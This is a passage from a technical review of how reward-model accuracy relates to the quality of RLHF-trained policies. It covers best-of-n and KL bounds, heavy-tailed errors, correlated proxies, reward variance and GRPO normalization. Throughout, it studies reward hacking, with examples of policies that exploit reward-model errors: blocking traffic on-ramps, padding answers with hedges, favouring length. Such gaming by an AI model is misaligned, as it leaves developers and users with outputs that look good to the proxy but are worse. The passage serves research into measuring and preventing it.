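or 13% at β = 1 and 96% at β = 0.5. Halving the penalty turns an occasional problem into nearly the whole output. Doubling the exploit's lead to 10 units would have the same effect, but the accuracy would still be 99.8%.

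The exploit is hard to detect from the KL divergence. At β = 1 the divergence is 0.5 nats, slightly less than the 0.6 nats for best-of-4, which would return the exploit only 0.4% of the time. KL divergence uses the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making one rare response 130 times as likely adds little to the divergence.

Training may stop well short of this optimum, because the policy has to sample an exploit before it can learn to repeat it. An exploit with a probability of one in 1,000 will turn up several times in a few thousand responses. One with a probability of one in a billion may never turn up, in which case the error is harmless. The formula would still give that exploit half of the output once its reward lead reached 21β.

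### From test error to error after optimization

The same reasoning applies to any kind of error. Let w(y) be the factor by which optimization changes the probability of response y. The average error after optimization is the average of w(y) × error(y) over the initial policy's responses, whereas a test on those responses gives each one a weight of 1. If w never exceeds W, the average size of the error grows at most W-fold, so low test error guarantees a small loss provided that it is low compared with 1/W.

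For best-of-n, W is n, so the accuracy needed to limit exploits depends on n. A reward model that misranks a share e of pairs could have an exploit in about e/2 of the policy's responses. At 90% accuracy, that would be 5% of responses, and best-of-64 would return an exploit 96% of the time. To be sure of keeping exploits below 5% of selections at n = 1,000, a developer would need an error rate of about 0.01%, far lower than any reward model achieves on a difficult benchmark. Most misrankings are not exploits, but an accuracy of 90% cannot rule exploits out.

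Theoretical work on best-of-n often uses the reward model's mean squared error instead. If ε is the root-mean-square error over the initial policy's responses, the average error on the selected responses is at most ε·n/√(2n − 1), which is 5.7ε for n = 64 and 22ε for n = 1,000. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) uses this measure and proves that good results also require coverage, meaning that the initial policy gives enough probability to good responses. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) shows that the regret of best-of-n can grow in proportion to ε√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove the growth with n. The selected response still has a higher proxy reward than a fresh sample with probability n/(n + 1), or 98% for n = 64, regardless of its true quality.

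*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) argues against measuring a reward model's error by squared error, because multiplying all rewards by ten changes the squared error but not which response best-of-n selects. The paper uses pairwise comparisons instead, which is closer to what benchmarks do, and proves that best-of-n is optimal when the proxy is close enough to the true reward by this measure. But it acknowledges that reward hacking can still occur when n is large. The one-in-a-thousand exploit shows why, since a pairwise error of 0.2% is negligible at n = 4 but disastrous at n = 1,000.

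Wen and colleagues base their definition of policy regret partly on *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024), whose subtitle is "Low training error does not guarantee low regret". The bound above explains why. Low error guarantees low regret only relative to how far optimization can shift the probabilities, and a benchmark score doesn't measure that shift.

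### Errors that are independent of quality

Accuracy would be enough if every error were random noise. In the independent-noise model that Wen and colleagues analyze, a fixed share d of the apparent gain is real, however hard one optimizes. With σᵣ² as the variance of the gold reward and σ² as that of the noise,

d = σᵣ² / (σᵣ² + σ²).

The sine formula that links d to accuracy, which is not in their paper, follows from a standard result about normal variables. The correlation between proxy and gold reward is √d, and the differences between two responses have the same correlation. Two normal variables with mean zero and correlation ρ have the same sign with probability 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The reward model ranks a pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign, which gives the formula solved for accuracy:

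accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d)/π.

| Accuracy | Share of the proxy gain that is real (d) | Gold gain from best-of-n, relative to selecting by gold reward (√d) |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 80% | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The last two columns correspond to different outcomes. At 80% accuracy, the proxy overstates the improvement by about half, which is a large proxy–gold gap, but the regret is modest because best-of-n still achieves 81% of the improvement that a perfect reward model would.

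If a reward model's errors are independent of response quality, neither best-of-n nor the KL-regularized optimum can lower average quality below its starting level, regardless of how the errors are distributed. Both multiply a response's probability by a factor that increases with its proxy reward. Among responses with the same error, the better ones have a higher proxy reward and so get a larger factor. If the policy ends up worse than the initial one, either the errors are related to quality or training went wrong in a way this calculation leaves out.

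Some of Wen and colleagues' best-of-n results may have missed the predicted curve simply because its derivation assumes that test pairs are two random responses from the policy, and RewardBench pairs are not. That would not explain why gold reward fell with the 15% flipped-label gold model. A fall requires errors that depend on quality, or independent noise with an unusual distribution, such as one with rare extreme values.

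The reward models differed only in randomly flipped labels, so it is a little surprising that they apparently still disagreed in systematic ways about the highest-scoring responses after training. Reward models trained on real preference data probably have more of these errors, because annotators share biases.

### Rare but extreme errors

Kwa and colleagues study what happens when independent noise is not normally distributed. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is error, and ask how quickly the probability of extreme values falls. A distribution is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x increases, meaning that exp(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every t > 0. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while power laws are heavy-tailed.

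Their first theorem says that one can raise the mean of a heavy-tailed distribution by any amount at almost no cost in KL divergence. The proof takes a high threshold t and raises the probability of exceeding it to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean, because the values above the threshold are all larger than t. The KL cost is roughly

(c/t) · log[c / (t·P(X > t))].

Suppose a distribution has the heavy tail P(X > x) = x⁻³. Raising its mean by 10 by moving probability above 1,000 takes a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution, while moving probability above a million takes 0.0003 nats. With the light tail P(X > x) = exp(−x), both take about 10 nats.

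For language models, the theorem requires that the reward depend only on the finished text and that the proxy reward be heavy-tailed, with a finite mean, under the initial policy. It doesn't require error and quality to be independent. Under these conditions, some policy has an arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost zero KL divergence from the initial policy. If true quality is light-tailed, the quality of such a policy doesn't collapse, but on average it is no better than the initial policy's, despite the higher proxy reward. A KL penalty does not prevent this outcome, which Kwa and colleagues call "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

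The average quality of the optimal policy grows without limit as β approaches zero if X and V are independent and both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and U has a continuous distribution. Because X and V are independent, the factor exp(U/β) is the product of exp(X/β) and exp(V/β), so quality improves as much as it would with a perfect reward model at the same β, and the noise only moves the policy further from where it started.

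Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker ones that seem sufficient are not. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality has a standard normal distribution. The reward model scores very good and very bad responses exactly right, but adds normal noise with variance 4 to the scores of responses within one standard deviation of the average. Its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet nearly all of the highest scores go to mediocre responses, because a mediocre response with a large positive error can outscore an excellent one. Keeping the 37% of responses with the highest scores gives an average quality of 0.74, keeping the top 14% gives 0.57, and keeping the top 2% gives 0.32. As selection becomes extreme, the average seems to recover and approach 1, rather than go to 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because the better of the mediocre responses need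 smaller errors to reach a very high score. Their conclusion holds either way, because average quality stays bounded while the proxy reward keeps growing.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also finds that the outcome depends decisively on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure. It distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption that goal and discrepancy are independent. It reports that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both are light-tailed, and gives an example of overoptimization with a heavy-tailed discrepancy. The light-tailed result is hard to reconcile with the example of mediocre responses, which is light-tailed throughout,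 unless the result covers only certain kinds of dependence.

Kwa and colleagues looked for signs of heavy-tailed errors in two reward models that had done reasonably well on RewardBench, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, with 7 billion. They plotted each model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling's scores for 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The smaller model's scores looked approximately normal, as did Starling's on the Llama text, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

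Random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, so they also searched for high-scoring sequences with a method designed for attacking language models. The highest-scoring sequence they found was so improbable that using it for 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13 nats, about as much as best-of-n with more than a million samples. Using it that often would raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

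These results suggest that heavy tails are not the usual cause of overoptimization. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall when optimizing against ordinary reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the reward model's errors depend on response quality. The evidence comes from only two small, old reward models and a search of a tiny fraction of possible sequences. The theorem proves only that a bad policy with a high reward exists, and Kwa and colleagues point out that training might well arrive at a different one. A bounded reward, such as a verifier's 0 or 1, can't have heavy tails, but it can still be exploited, since a wrong answer that the verifier accepts earns as much as a right one.

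### A proxy that stays correlated where it was tested

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) makes no assumption about the shape of the errors. It assumes only that the proxy and true reward are correlated (r > 0) over the behavior of a base policy, which for a language model would be the initial policy. It defines reward hacking as optimizing such a proxy and ending up with a lower true reward than the base policy. In one example, a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed and the goal is short commutes. The two go together when people drive normally. But a policy trained on average speed learned to block the highway on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast and left the cars on the ramps waiting.

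Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower limit on how far the true reward can fall. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a tighter version. Scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the initial policy, and let G be the gain in proxy reward. Then

gain in true reward ≥ r·G − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − G²).

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over the optimized policy's responses, minus 1. The theorem requires that the correlation be r under the initial policy and that the optimized policy never do anything that has zero probability under the initial one.

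For best-of-n, χ² is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), so we can compare the guarantee with less extreme cases. The table shows the gain in true reward for three invented cases, all with a correlation of 0.95. In the first, the error is independent normal noise. In the second, the proxy is perfect except on 1 response in 1,000, an exploit that it scores 5 standard deviations above average but whose true quality is 5 below. The third is the worst case the theorem allows for normally distributed proxy scores.

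| n | Independent noise | One exploit in 1,000 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 64 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 256 | 2.7 | 1.1 | −0.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | −1.9 | −3.7 |

At n = 16 the kind of error hardly matters in the first two cases, but at n = 1,000 it determines whether optimization makes the output better or worse. Ranking accuracy would be misleading here, because it is 90% for the reward model with independent noise, which keeps improving the output, but 99.8% for the one with the exploit.

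The worst case is a limit on how badly a reward model can do, not a forecast. It occurs when the true reward is low on exactly the responses that best-of-n favors most at that value of n. Real preferences have no reason to follow this pattern, so a typical reward model should do better, but we can't tell how much better from its correlation or accuracy.

The second condition of the theorem matters more in practice. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation does not constrain behavior that the reference policy never shows, so the true reward for that behavior can be arbitrarily low. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so the condition always holds formally. But suppose a response had a probability of 10⁻¹² under the reference policy and the trained policy now gives it 1% of the time. This alone makes χ² about 100 million, and with r = 0.95 the theorem would permit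 a loss of about 3,000 standard deviations. A bound that loose is useless, and no test set sampled from the reference policy would have included the response.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked whether the correlation breaks down when a language model is trained. They used a large reward model as the true reward and a smaller one as the proxy, and confirmed that the two were correlated on the initial policy's responses. They then trained with PPO, using five random seeds for each setting:

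| Policy | Median true reward | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 16.37 | 0.00 |
| Trained without a penalty | 9.16 | 0.80 |
| Trained with a KL penalty | 16.81 | 0.27 |
| Trained with a χ² penalty | 16.94 | 0.07 |

Without a penalty, the policy ended far below its starting point. Independent noise could not have caused this at the optimum, so the proxy's errors were probably concentrated on poor responses. Both penalties prevented the collapse, but the gains over the initial policy were small, and the difference between the two penalties was within the variation across seeds. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose each penalty's strength using the true reward, which a developer cannot do. For their other environments, they trained a policy directly on the true reward to see how much improvement was possible. They didn't do this for the language model because they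 found that, with enough optimization, the policy could hack the large reward model too.

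## Can a less accurate reward model be the better training signal?

A less accurate reward model can produce a better policy when training is short. Policy gradient methods respond to the size of score differences as well as their order, so a reward model that ranks every response correctly but scores them all nearly the same may barely change the policy. The theory behind this is sound, but it concerns how fast the policy learns, and it is less clear how relevant it is to methods that rescale rewards, such as GRPO.

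### Two reward models with the same ranking

Suppose a policy answers a prompt with a good, a middling or a poor response, each with probability 1/3, and two reward models both rank the three correctly. One gives them widely spaced scores and the other gives them nearly equal scores. The advantage of a response is r(x, y) − r̄(x), where r(x, y) is its score and r̄(x) is the average score of the policy's responses to the prompt. Reward variance is the average squared advantage over those responses.

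| | Wide | Narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (good, middling, poor) | 0.90, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.52, 0.50, 0.48 |
| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Reward variance | 0.107 | 0.00027 |
| Advantages | +0.40, 0, −0.40 | +0.02, 0, −0.02 |
| Advantages divided by the standard deviation | +1.22, 0, −1.22 | +1.22, 0, −1.22 |

The simplest kind of policy stores a separate adjustable number for each possible response. The gradient for each number is the response's probability times its advantage, so the narrow reward model changes this policy 20 times more slowly at first.

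With a KL penalty, the spread of scores also affects the final policy. By the formula for the optimal policy, a penalty of β = 0.1 gives the good response a probability of 98% under the wide reward model but only 40% under the narrow one. Dividing β by 20 would raise the probability under the narrow model to 98% as well, so in this example the problem is only the scale of the scores. The problem is harder to fix when the scores are narrow on some prompts and wide on others, because no single multiplier suits both.

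### Why low reward variance slows learning

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove a version of this for language models. Let V be the reward variance under the initial policy, averaged over the training prompts, with all rewards between −1 and 1. The time t that training needs to raise the average reward on a prompt by γ satisfies

t ≥ min{1 − exp(−γ/9), 1 − exp(−7/(3β))} / (8·L²·J²·V^(1/3)).

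L is the maximum response length in tokens, and J is an upper limit on how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters. The bound applies whether progress is measured by the proxy or the gold reward, so low variance in the proxy also slows improvement in the gold reward.

The proof starts from the fact that small advantages make a small gradient. A small gradient could still grow quickly, so Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small as well. The policy therefore starts on a plateau, where no small change in its parameters changes the average reward much.

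Cutting V by a factor of 1,000 makes the minimum time ten times longer. The bound is much too loose to predict actual training times, since at L = 512, the limit in the experiments, 8L² alone is about 2 million. It also assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The theorem does not guarantee fast learning when variance is high, but *MMR1* (2025) proves that for REINFORCE, a basic policy gradient method, the expected improvement in the reward being optimized is at least proportional to the prompt's reward variance. Quality need not improve when that reward does.

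The second theorem of Razin and colleagues compares two reward models for the simple policy with one adjustable number per response. For any initial policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise gold reward by a given amount. There is also a reward model that trains the policy quickly, even though its accuracy is at most 2 divided by the number of possible responses, or 0.2% if there are 1,000. It scores a single good response far above the rest and ranks all the others backward. Training time is then inversely proportional to that response's initial probability. The rare exploit was the opposite case, because nearly every ranking was right except the top one.

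The theorem does not imply that accuracy is harmful. Its general version holds for almost any two accuracies, whichever is higher, so there are both good and bad training signals at nearly every accuracy level. Razin and colleagues also expect accurate reward models to be less prone to hacking, and they prove that a perfectly accurate one is always optimal for best-of-n. Shang and colleagues build on the idea that some reward errors are harmless or even beneficial.

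A third theorem shows that the best reward model can depend on the initial policy. Suppose responses A and B are both good, but one reward model gives a high score only to A and the other only to B. A policy that often writes A but almost never writes B will learn quickly from the first reward model and slowly from the second, which gives nearly all of the policy's responses the same low score. This might help explain why the Llama-based reward models of Malik and colleagues did well in best-of-16 but barely improved a Tulu policy in PPO. Low reward variance would produce that pattern, but so would other problems.

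### A perfectly accurate reward model in practice

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, with RLOO. This method samples several responses per prompt (here two) and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. They used the reward model ArmoRM as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on pairs that ArmoRM had labeled, varying the share of prompts whose responses came from the initial policy. They made a sixth by multiplying ArmoRM's scores by 0.001 on half of the training prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt.

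| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on other models' responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with policy responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Shrunken ArmoRM | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM (gold) | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

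Before measuring variance, the researchers rescaled each reward model so that its scores on 5,000 responses to 500 prompts had a standard deviation of 1. The variance in the table is therefore roughly the share of the total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. This share is about a quarter for ArmoRM, and the rest comes from differences between prompts, which cannot help the policy choose among responses to the same prompt.

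Training on the shrunken ArmoRM raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models. More surprisingly, training on a proxy beat training on the gold reward itself for the first couple of epochs. The result for the shrunken model is convincing but somewhat artificial, because the model gives almost no signal on half of the prompts. Real reward models may have low variance on some prompts, but their scores are probably not shrunk by a factor of 1,000.

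This experiment cannot separate variance from accuracy among the five trained proxies, because both rank the proxies in the same order. The Pearson correlation between variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses is 0.999. Accuracy looks like a poor guide only when the sixth reward model is included. The five proxies do show that accuracy on other models' responses can be misleading, because the two proxies at the extremes swap order when accuracy is measured on those responses instead of the policy's own.

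Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a smaller policy and several other changes. The table gives Pearson correlations across the six reward models after one epoch, which in their setup is half a pass through the prompts. The third column uses accuracy on the policy's responses, and the last column averages variance with accuracy on both kinds of responses.

| Experiment | Variance and proxy gain | Variance and gold gain | Accuracy and gold gain | Combined measure and gold gain |
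|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.98 | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.94 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1B, rewards rescaled differently | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-1B, different gold model | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B, different initial training | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Variance predicts the proxy gain well, though partly by construction, since a policy that moves up one standard deviation gains more points when the standard deviation is larger. Its correlation with the gold gain is strong only in the first experiment. With six reward models, a correlation must reach about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and the correlations in the other four experiments are well below that. The combined measure does better in most experiments, which makes sense if a policy needs a signal that is large enough to learn from and points in the right direction.

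The third row is also hard for the theory to explain. For that row, the researchers divided each reward model's scores by the square root of its average variance, which gives all six models the same V. The theorem then sets the same minimum time for all of them, so it cannot explain the differences that remained. However, models with the same average variance can still differ in how that variance is spread across prompts. Even with its scores shrunk, ArmoRM would still have had almost no signal on half of its prompts.

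### Different policies, different reward models

A second set of experiments used four public reward models and six initial policies. The first row of the table gives each reward model's RewardBench score, and the other rows give gains in gold reward, averaged over three runs.

| Initial policy and optimizer | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
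| RewardBench score | 90.9 | 88.4 | 74.5 | 65.4 |
| Pythia-1B, RLOO | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, RLOO | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, RLOO | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B, RLOO | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, RLOO | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, RLOO | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
| Pythia-1B, GRPO | 0.067 | 0.131 | 0.101 | 0.080 |
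| Llama-3.2-1B, GRPO | 0.281 | 0.290 | 0.274 | 0.279 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, GRPO | 0.159 | 0.150 | 0.139 | 0.140 |

The best reward model changes with the policy, as the third theorem allows. But RewardBench scores predicted the results better than the paper's argument would suggest. In the RLOO runs, the reward model with the highest benchmark score produced the largest gold gain for four of the six policies, although its lead on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct was within the variation between runs. The reward model with the lowest score never produced the largest gain and produced the smallest for four policies.

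RM-Gemma-2B, the lowest scorer, had the highest reward variance and produced the largest proxy gain for all six policies. Training Pythia-2.8B on it raised the proxy reward by 0.583 but the gold reward by only 0.094. Training the same policy on GRM-Llama-3.2-3B raised the proxy reward by about half as much (0.288) but the gold reward by more (0.167). High variance made the policy learn quickly, but much of the proxy gain from RM-Gemma-2B did not carry over to the gold reward.

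### Does reward normalization remove the effect?

GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards for the same prompt. In the example with three responses, the wide and narrow reward models therefore produce identical advantages. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per prompt, the advantages depend only on the sign of the reward difference, so a gap of 0.001 counts as much as a gap of 10. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which matters only when the standard deviation is tiny.

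Razin and colleagues did not prove their theorems for this rescaled update, and their GRPO runs used only the four public reward models. Running GRPO with the shrunken ArmoRM would have tested the effect of normalization directly. Normalization should restore most of the signal that the shrinking removed, so a policy trained on that reward model would probably have learned much faster with GRPO than with RLOO.

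In the GRPO runs the researchers did perform, the choice of reward model still mattered, and the best one still differed between Pythia-1B and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. These runs don't show that reward variance was the reason. The researchers apparently sampled two responses per prompt here too, in which case the size of the gap between their rewards could hardly have affected the updates. GRM-Gemma-2-2B and GRM-Llama-3.2-3B were equally accurate on Pythia-1B's responses (70.0%), but GRM-Llama-3.2-3B produced only half the gain in gold reward despite its higher variance (0.528 against 0.405). Something other than accuracy or variance must have made the difference, such as which responses each reward model misjudged.

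Normalization can also turn noise into a large training signal. If the three responses in the example were equally good and had scores of 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 by chance, GRPO would still give them advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in a normalized update has a lower bound inversely proportional to the reward variance. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), which studies image generators, calls this effect "illusory advantage" and argues that it drives reward hacking.

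*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation of each prompt's rewards. Removing the division raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of chat prompts judged by GPT-4o, from 57.0% to 61.2%. It made little difference in mathematics, where the rewards were an exact 0 or 1. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues for keeping the division, which it interprets as a way of taking larger steps on prompts where the objective is smoother. It proves faster convergence than unnormalized REINFORCE under certain assumptions. Both results could be right, because the division amplifies small reward differences, which helps only if they reflect real differences in quality.

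### Faster learning or a better final policy?

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a study of noisy verifiers, distinguishes how fast a policy improves from the performance it eventually reaches. The theorems of Razin and colleagues are about how fast it improves. They found that the gold reward levels off sooner when training on a proxy than when training on the gold reward itself, and may later fall because of hacking. Policies trained with accurate reward models also reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence from the initial policy. A policy trained with a less accurate reward model can therefore be ahead after two epochs but fall behind by the end of the sixth.

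The speed of learning still matters because developers often train for only a few epochs, but they have other ways to increase it than choosing a less accurate reward model. The simplest would be to multiply all rewards by a constant. This did not change the trends in preliminary experiments by Razin and colleagues, who point out that it amplifies noise along with the signal. Another likely reason is that their optimizer, Adam, largely cancels the overall size of the gradient. Sampling more responses per prompt would reduce the noise but require more compute.

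### The accuracy paradox

The idea that moderate accuracy might be best is older than this theory. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found that reward models of moderate accuracy produced the best policies on all three tasks they tested. They used PPO to train three T5 models, the largest with under a billion parameters, to write long answers to factual questions, and stopped training if the KL divergence passed a threshold. Their reward models, based on a small network, Longformer, judged relevance, factuality or completeness. They saved each reward model at many points in its training, which gave accuracies of 49–69% for relevance, 64–77% for factuality and 44–70% for completeness.

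The finding is weaker than its name suggests. Chen and colleagues measured policy quality with three other reward models, whose accuracies (69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%) were barely higher than those of the best reward models being tested. They list only one random seed. Each task also had a single most accurate checkpoint and many moderately accurate ones, so if the results were noisy, a moderate checkpoint would usually produce the top-scoring policy even if accuracy helped a little. Chen and colleagues suggest that very accurate reward models cause overfitting, but they did not test this separately.

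Reward variance offers a partial explanation. The reward models that trained the best policies gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but less variable rewards for factuality. Larger experiments give little reason to prefer moderately accurate reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters by using each to train the same 7-billion-parameter policy, and the largest produced the best chat results. The smallest tended to reward longer answers, and the policy exploited this tendency. RewardBench scores broadly matched these results but did not always predict which reward model would train the better policy.

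### Slow learning and hacking need different remedies

Slow learning and hacking can lead to the same disappointing gold reward, but they look different during training. In slow learning, a developer can see that the proxy reward hardly rises, whereas in hacking it rises as expected and only an independent measure of quality reveals the problem. A highly accurate reward model can still cause either problem, as the narrow reward model (100% accurate) and the one with the one-in-a-thousand exploit (99.8%) show.

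Raising the reward variance helps with slow learning only if the added variance reflects quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang et al., 2026) argues that score differences between equally good responses are harmful because the policy can learn to exploit them. In one example, the prompt was to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, which has several correct answers. A Skywork reward model gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, while Jack Sock, a wrong answer, got −18.8. Most of this spread is unrelated to correctness, since the two correct answers are 18 points apart.

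Their remedy is to group responses whose scores are too close to distinguish reliably and give every response in a group the same reward. They estimate how reliable a score is by running the reward model four times with a few of its internal connections randomly switched off. In one experiment, they built a reward model that mostly favored correct answers but also slightly favored hedging words such as "possibly". When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on the raw scores with GRPO, it filled its answers with hedges and became less accurate as training continued. With grouped scores, it hedged less and stayed accurate.

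Across four public reward models, two KL penalties and three tests, grouping the scores improved the result by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons and made no clear difference in the other 14. In some of those 10, training still lowered the policy's test score, but by less than training on raw scores did. For example, the policy scored 47.2 on a mathematics test before training. After training with the reward model GRM and the weaker penalty, it scored 39.5 with raw scores and 45.9 with grouped scores.

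Grouping can cause the problem that Razin and colleagues describe. If all eight responses to a prompt fall into one group, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, even if some responses were slightly better than others. Viswanathan and colleagues acknowledge that their method may slow learning and lower the best performance a policy can reach. A stronger KL penalty has the same trade-off. Weakening the penalty or amplifying small reward differences makes the policy learn faster from both the reward model's correct scores and its errors.

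## Do more accurate judges and verifiers hold up better as rewards?

Large gains in accuracy usually make a judge or verifier a better reward, but small gains are a poor guide, and in several experiments the less accurate of two judges trained the better policy. The evidence is hardest to interpret for judges that reason before giving a verdict. They tend to score higher on benchmarks, but whether they train better policies seems to depend on how they learned to reason and on which gold judge evaluates the policies.

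### Reasoning judges and direct verdicts in creative writing

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared two kinds of generative judge. A direct-verdict judge reads two stories and answers A or B, while a reasoning judge writes out its reasoning first. The researchers built both kinds from Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

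Their gold judge was a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters that gives direct verdicts. They trained it on 21,000 pairs of stories from Reddit, treating the story with more votes as the better one, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labeled about 22,000 pairs for training the smaller judges. The direct-verdict judges learned by supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. The reasoning judges learned by GRPO, which rewarded correct verdicts regardless of the quality of the reasoning.

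The judges then trained policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online DPO. In ordinary DPO, developers collect the pairs of responses before training starts. In online DPO, the current policy writes two new responses to each prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the policy updates before it writes the next batch. The judge therefore has to assess text that changes as the policy learns, as in PPO, but it supplies only a ranking and no scores. If y⁺ is the response that the judge prefers and y⁻ is the other one, the loss is

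−log σ(βΔ), where Δ = log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − log[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)].

Here σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)), π is the policy being trained and π_ref is a frozen reference policy. Δ measures how much more strongly the policy favors y⁺ over y⁻ than the reference does, and a smaller β lets the policy move further from the reference. A wrong verdict swaps y⁺ and y⁻, which changes the gradient by β∇Δ. Since ∇Δ differs from pair to pair, two judges with the same accuracy can push the policy in different directions if they misjudge different pairs.

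At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the direct-verdict judges did on 1,000 pairs of human-written stories. The gold judge then compared the policies' stories every ten steps over about 460 steps, and the researchers converted its verdicts into Elo ratings, a scale like Chatbot Arena's. For each judge size, the table shows how much higher the peak rating was when training with the direct-verdict judge than with the reasoning judge.

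| Policy | Judge | Lead of the direct-verdict judge | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The less accurate direct-verdict judges trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings. Their policies led by 126 points on average, enough to win about two in three comparisons. These policies also declined less, ending 60 points below their peak on average, compared with 130 for the policies trained by reasoning judges. The decline from the peak is a more direct sign of reward hacking than the difference in points between the policies.

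These eight results are not fully independent, because the same two 4-billion-parameter judges account for four of them. Each rating curve comes from a single training run, and the intervals don't include variation between runs. Picking each run's highest snapshot could favor a lucky one, but averaging the five highest gives nearly the same result, with an average lead of 107 points and the same seven wins.

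### Where accuracy helped and where it didn't

Raychev and colleagues also trained policies with seven successive checkpoints of the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. The judge's accuracy rose from 59.7% to 82.3% across these checkpoints, but the checkpoint with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than the final one. This comparison is better controlled than the one between the two kinds of judge, because the base model, response format and training method stay the same. However, the result comes from only one pair of checkpoints, and the ratings are noisy. In another of their experiments, a policy's gold rating rose by 128 points between consecutive snapshots, ten steps apart.

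Other results in the paper suggest that accuracy helps. Judges trained on the gold labels were much more accurate than the original Qwen3 models, and policies trained against them reached higher peak ratings. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, training the judge raised the peak rating from 476 to 961 for judges that gave direct verdicts and from 542 to 803 for reasoning judges.

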